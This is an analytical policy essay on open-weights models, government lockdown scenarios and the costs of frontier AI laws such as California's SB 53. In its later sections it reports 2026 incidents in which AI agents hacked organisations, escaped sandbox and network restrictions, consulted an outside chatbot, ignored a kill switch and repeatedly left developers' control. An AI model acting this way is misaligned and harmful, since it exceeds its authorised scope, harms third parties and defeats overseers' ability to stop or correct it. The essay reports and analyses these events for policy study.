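Dean Ball favours waiting before imposing costly rules, but he is critical of open weights. He calls them "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models, and he expects that if they dominate, the state will end up providing AI. Truth on the Market argues that he misunderstands how markets create value. Someone who fears a rush to AGI could agree with Ball that open weights discourage investment and see that as a reason to support them.

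### Leicht's account of a gradual lockdown

In principle a closed model can become open later, but Leicht's *Locked Down* gives a reason to doubt that governments will allow it. He expects the US government to close off access to frontier AI in small steps, each of which will look reasonable at the time.

The early steps need no new law. Officials tell developers that they want a say in security decisions, and developers comply for fear of something worse. According to Leicht, by August 2026 the government had stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its most capable models, and had told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models temporarily. The June directive showed what might happen to developers that left officials out of these decisions.

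Next, Leicht expects officials to discourage open models without banning them, by tightening procurement rules and quietly pressuring the cloud companies that host them. Executive Order 14409 also has the National Security Agency decide which models matter for national security. The government can examine those models for about four weeks before release, and Leicht thinks officials who see a model first will soon find reasons to delay it. In the last stage, a president could use existing emergency and export laws to turn a private developer into something close to a government body.

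Open source comes first in this sequence because the objection to it is simple enough to state in a few words, that anyone can train the safeguards out. Officials can apply the same reasoning to closed models. Rivals might train a copy on a model's answers, paying customers might get past its safeguards, and thieves might steal the weights from a badly protected data centre. Developers can only answer that each of these is unlikely or would take time, and Leicht doubts that this will satisfy an intelligence official.

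Leicht thinks a government could use the best models to monitor everyone else's chips and research, and so keep AI contained in a way that was not possible with encryption. If so, a decision to keep models closed could become as hard to reverse as a decision to publish their weights.

Leicht does not want to stop all of this, because he thinks the security risks are real. He wants civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators to share the power. He also advises supporters of open source to study how to remove dangerous abilities so that nobody can easily train them back in. Moonshot says it has begun to do this.

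His account is a forecast, and he admits that officials often partly reverse these steps. Policy on open models has so far been looser than he expected. In August the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary reviews (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

### Policy from 2024 to late 2026

Biden's executive order asked for advice on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, gave it in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. In January 2025 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The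 Trump administration dropped those controls in May.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models. It described them as strategically valuable because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt American ones as a standard. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly.

The EU's AI Act partly exempts developers who publish models under a free and open-source licence. They do not have to prepare most of the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and business customers, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that DeepSeek used 4.2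 × 10^24 for V3.2. Both were among the strongest open models of that winter, and both estimates are below the threshold, though the European Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed giving the government stronger powers over AI models. A House bill would authorise it to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), and Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let it block unsafe ones (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the developer is American, a power to block releases can work as well for open models as for closed ones. But a shutdown order would not remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

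Other proposals concern Chinese models in particular:

- In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions over distillation were possible. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations responded with a letter against broad restrictions on open models, Lawfare reports.
- In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
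- In November, officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* adds that the government had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.
- The same month, two Republican committee chairmen called for banning Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, according to agency copy in Al-Ahed News' *US Lawmakers Push to Ban Chinese AI Models in Federal Systems*.

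These measures might reduce American dependence on Chinese software, but they would not take a model away from an attacker. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes both banning open models and exempting them from safety rules, and argues that every developer should reduce the foreseeable risks of its models. Such work would help most before a model is released.

China's government is the one best placed to delay the leading open models. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required companies to register exports of them in the meantime. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) explains that the controls would cover running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not using a model in China over the internet. This could lead Chinese developers to keep their best models closed.

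So far the controls look permissive. Within a week, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the procedures for publishing models and licensing them abroad, according to a state media account cited in *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (The Business Times, 2026). The account did not identify the models. *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (The Standard) reports that China's commerce ministry has also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

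### Whether early choices about openness set the path

Publishing weights is irreversible, but it is path-dependent in Pierson's sense only if each step also makes it harder to switch to an alternative. There is some sign of this in business. The House Republicans' investigation found that the maker of Cursor had built its main model on one of Moonshot's, and that Airbnb used Alibaba's models for customer support. But a company can switch to another set of weights much more easily than a typist can learn a new keyboard layout.

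The main objection to the claim is that other developers quickly make up for one country's restraint. Just Security argues that ending American open releases would probably not slow China and would shift the world towards Chinese models. Meta provides a rough test. Its Llama models were among the best open models in 2024, but in April 2026 it released its new flagship, Muse Spark, without the weights. Chinese companies had already taken the lead in open models by then, and open models moved closer to the frontier in hacking. This shows that open models can keep advancing without their best-known American supporter, but not what a ban would do, because Meta's change was a company's decision rather than a law and Chinese developers had been improving for years anyway.

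However, the objection applies only to decisions to withhold a model. Other developers can undo such a decision by publishing an equivalent, but nobody can undo a release. If five developers could each release a dangerous model, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding it back, the chance that all five would do so is about 59%. With ten developers, it is about 35%. A country that chooses restraint therefore needs the others to agree, while one country that chooses openness can decide the outcome for all of them.

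How long a published model matters depends on what it can do. Nobody can withdraw Llama 3.1, but it is now so far behind that its 2024 release hardly affects what an attacker can do. A model that is good at hacking also becomes less dangerous as defenders fix the weaknesses it can find. A model that helped people design a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades, because nobody can update the human immune system the way they update software. The decisions made about open models in 2023 and 2024 may therefore have mattered much less than the decision whether to release the first one that gives serious help with biological weapons.

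For AGI, the lag may matter most. If the lag is still about four months when someone builds AGI, and other developers publish what they build, many groups could have the weights for an AGI model before the first developer had used its lead to dominate the others. That would make MacAskill's scenario of a single power fixing its constitution forever less likely, but it would also make any agreement to stop less likely. Even if anyone could download the weights, the computing power needed to run AGI might still limit its use to a few governments and companies.

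## What regulation costs frontier developers, and what it changes

Few companies can afford the computing power to train a frontier model, so a law on frontier development binds only a handful of them. Critics call such laws a burden, which can refer to three different effects. A rule can slow progress, for example by making developers wait for approval. It can change which firms compete, if only the largest can afford to comply. It can also change how existing firms behave, for example by making them test for dangerous abilities before a release. These effects can occur separately. For example, the largest developers might each spend $1 billion complying with a rule that barely delays AGI. A rule that let an official refuse permission could delay it for years, even if it cost almost nothing to administer.

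### What the rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original training, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. The law firm ZwillGen says that anyone who releases a model above the threshold must publish a short report on topics such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

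Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no standards for these frameworks and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks. But a company violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. These developers must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

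New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it applies to any covered model developed, deployed or operated in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. Large developers must register with a new state office and, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), pay assessments to the state. Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California law but also requires independent audits.

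The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and hacking. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, saying the code went further than the Act, but the Act still binds Meta.

| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside evaluation |
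|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Compulsory |
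| EU AI Act and code | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Expected under the code, with exceptions |

The EU can fine large developers far more than California or New York can. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum is $3 billion. If that company thought it had a 10% chance of paying the maximum, it would expect to lose $300 million in Europe but only $100,000 in California, which is less than one engineer's salary. California's law therefore depends mostly on companies' fear of bad publicity and lawsuits.

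None of these laws requires a developer to wait for government approval of a model. They can delay a release only by the time it takes to run the tests and write the documents.

### What compliance costs

There is little good evidence on what frontier laws cost. The closest official figure is the Commerce Department's estimate that its abandoned reporting rule would have taken all the companies combined up to 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would be up to $1 million a year. The rule would have required only reports, so a law that also required audits and a safety framework would cost more.

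If a developer employed 50 people to comply with all four laws, at $500,000 each, and paid $10 million for audits, it would spend $35 million a year. These figures are guesses, and deliberately high. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to figures compiled by the *Financial Times*, or an average of about $181 billion each. Compliance would add about 0.02% to that average.

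The comparison makes the laws look somewhat less costly than they are, because much of the $725 billion pays for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers. The $35 million is a quarter of the roughly $140 million it costs to train a model with 10^26 operations. It would be 7% of revenue for a developer that had just passed $500 million, although such a company would probably spend less on compliance than Alphabet.

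Staff time may also be a better measure than money. If 20 of the 50 people were safety researchers from a team of 100, compliance would take up a fifth of the company's safety research capacity. As with a lost lead, how much this mattered would depend on whether they spent the time on useful tests or on rewriting the same report for three states. California and New York ask for broadly similar documents, so a company can prepare one set and meet the shortest deadline everywhere.

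### Whether small firms are exempt

For small firms, the published estimates concern other laws. Rinehart (2025) used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost individual firms between $2 million and $6 million over ten years. For a company with $5 million in annual revenue, that would be 4–12% of revenue every year. Language models' estimates are weaker evidence than companies' accounts, and AEI, the free-market think tank that published these, calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". AB 1018 was also aimed at companies that use software to make important decisions, most of which will never train a frontier model.

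The American frontier laws exempt nearly all small firms. California legislators added a revenue threshold, first $100 million and then $500 million, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The EU's rules apply from a much lower threshold. The table converts the compute thresholds into money, assuming cost rises in proportion to compute.

| Training compute | Rough cost of training | Duties that begin there |
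|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | $140,000 | EU: technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| 10^25 operations | $14 million | EU: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| 10^26 operations | $140 million | California and New York: basic transparency and incident reports |
| 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $140 million | California and New York: safety frameworks and regular risk summaries |

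A start-up that spent $1 million on training would have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though it would have some in Europe. If it raised $140 million for a larger model before it had much revenue, California would require a report from it. It might face no penalty for failing to provide one, because the law provides for fines only against large developers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

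The thresholds are hard to apply. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that there is no standard way to decide which activities count. For example, a company that uses a huge model to write training data for a small one could count the huge model's compute or leave it out, and that choice might determine whether the law applies.

The thresholds may also miss dangerous models. As of May 2026, Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Epoch relies on public information, and several leading developers keep their training compute secret, so the law probably covers more models than Epoch lists. But by Epoch's estimates, the strongest Chinese open models of last winter fell below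 even the EU's higher threshold. The industry group Chamber of Progress similarly complained that compute thresholds label harmless models as risky and overlook small dangerous ones, as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports. The group was lobbying, but its claim about small dangerous models has some support.

So far SB 53 does not seem to have driven investors away. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, more than all other states combined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). About half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against predictions of an exodus, since nobody knows how much investors would have spent without the law.

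### Products withheld from Europe

The best-documented sign that regulation burdens developers is that companies have released products later in Europe, or not at all. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. In June, Ireland's privacy regulator had said Google had not given it enough information about how Bard would protect people's data. In 2024 Apple held back Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms work with rivals' products. European iPhone users got them in spring 2025, about five months after Americans. Meta also withheld its image-processing Llama models in the EU for regulatory reasons.

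The delays happened, but the explanations for them come partly from companies with a stake in the debate. Apple was in dispute with the European Commission over the Digital Markets Act and had a motive to show Europeans what they were missing because of the law. Google's delay is better evidence, because the regulator itself explained it.

All of these delays happened before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and they resulted from privacy and competition law, so they do not show how much the AI Act's frontier rules burden developers. The delays also did not stop anyone from training a model. Google kept building Bard's successor during the four months that Europeans waited for Bard. A company that loses enough European revenue may have less to spend on research, but a delay of a few months in one market is unlikely to change who builds AGI or when.

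### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

Developers now publish the documents the law requires. Anthropic, for instance, published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, just before the law took effect. A change in their behavior is much harder to show, because legislators copied the duties from what leading companies were already doing. According to CSIS, governments and companies developed their standards together, with many of the same experts advising on both sides of the Atlantic. CSIS also found that the proposals that went furthest beyond industry practice failed.

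The surviving rules are cheap partly because companies complained about the expensive ones. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and no later state law contains that duty. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed the requirement. New York also dropped compulsory audits after fierce opposition. Nobody can yet check whether the complaints were justified, but Illinois will provide a test once its audits begin.

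Some companies have weakened their frameworks since SB 53 passed. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 does not forbid this, but a company that changes its framework must publish the new version and give its reasons.

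The law may even discourage ambitious promises, since a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one. Competition is a likelier explanation in Anthropic's case, because its new policy makes a pause depend on whether the company has a significant lead. But the law still gives companies a reason to promise less. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. An obvious way for companies to avoid such accusations is to write vaguer frameworks.

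### The incident that nobody had to report

Before California's SB 53, companies decided for themselves whether to report an accident to a government. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no information about any system at Meta for reporting serious incidents. The law should have changed that, and its first serious test was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI did not have to report the attack. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. But nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the law excludes deception during an evaluation, which OpenAI was conducting. At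 a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress at the time, but he may be right about reporting, since SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly and would have required a report within 72 hours. Some supporters also suggest that its audits could have helped prevent such attacks, but that is speculation, because an auditor might have missed the flaw in OpenAI's test environment just as OpenAI did.

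OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. Companies rarely ask for rules they expect to ruin them, so the request is some evidence that OpenAI can afford the monitoring. OpenAI might also have wanted to impose on competitors a cost it had already accepted.

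California's strongest action against OpenAI so far relies on much older kinds of law. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company for unfair business practices and public nuisance. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. If Bonta wins, the order could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum fine.

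Part of his case is that OpenAI misled people by promising strict controls that it did not maintain. This suggests that disclosure rules could matter even when fines are small, because a prosecutor or a customer can compare a company's published safety commitments with its behaviour. However, OpenAI made many such statements voluntarily, so the suit is not clear evidence that SB 53 made a difference.

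### What did slow frontier training in 2026

Companies did interrupt frontier work in 2026, and for much longer than it takes to fill in a form.

| Company | What it stopped | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (August) | Reinforcement learning of its latest models for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face and concern about its models' hacking ability |
| OpenAI (August) | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
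| Anthropic (August) | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its own models' break-ins at real organisations |
| OpenAI (September) | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | No end date announced | Agents that got around network restrictions |

Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to the probing of US government websites that summer. *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, in Tom's Hardware, adds that one agent did not respond to a "kill switch". OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised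 scope in internal tests. By 1 December the UK AI Security Institute had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had probably resumed at least some of the work.

Even a short pause can cost more than a year of compliance. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing power for training and leaves it idle for two weeks, it wastes about $385 million, eleven times the $35 million assumed above. It could recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers.

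No law is known to have required these pauses. SB 53 does not require developers to stop training, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Bonta announced his subpoena on 30 September, after all the pauses had begun. The law may have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI's framework called for strong safeguards around its most dangerous models and SB 53 made it illegal to ignore the framework. But a possible $1 million fine is a poor explanation for a decision that may have cost hundreds of millions. OpenAI had stronger reasons to stop, including the risk of another attack, lawsuits from victims and stricter laws.

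One government order, the June export directive, interrupted Anthropic's business, but it affected finished models and relied on export powers, not an AI safety law. Florida's attorney general has since asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight. If the court agreed, the resulting legal duty would directly slow frontier training, also without a new AI law.

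People who worry that regulation is burdensome can fairly cite these cases, which show that officials with broad powers can halt a product overnight, whatever the frontier laws require. But the cases give little support to the claim that disclosure rules like SB 53 slow progress.

### Why it is hard to measure results

The reports that would show whether SB 53 works are mostly secret. California exempts incident reports from its public records law to protect trade secrets and security, and publishes only anonymous yearly summaries, the first due in 2027. The attack on Hugging Face did not count as a critical incident, so the summary could list none for that year even though AI agents hacked several organisations.

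Catastrophes are also too rare for people to tell whether a law prevents them. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a law cuts it to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95% with the law and 90% without it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the law had worked, even though it had halved the risk.

Near misses are more common, so they would be more informative. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that number fell to 40 in a comparable period after a rule took effect, the drop would probably not be due to chance. But a company that began monitoring its agents more carefully might find more incidents while causing fewer,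 so the count would be useful only if every developer looked equally hard and used the same definition. OpenAI's proposed amendment would be a step towards this if California adopted it.

Outsiders can measure some conduct directly. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Researchers could repeat the count once the New York and Illinois laws have been in force for a year, and compare companies above the laws' thresholds with developers just below them. If both groups tested more, pressure from customers or fear after the 2026 attacks would be as good an explanation as the laws. If only the covered companies tested more, that would be the first good evidence that a cheap rule had changed what frontier developers do.
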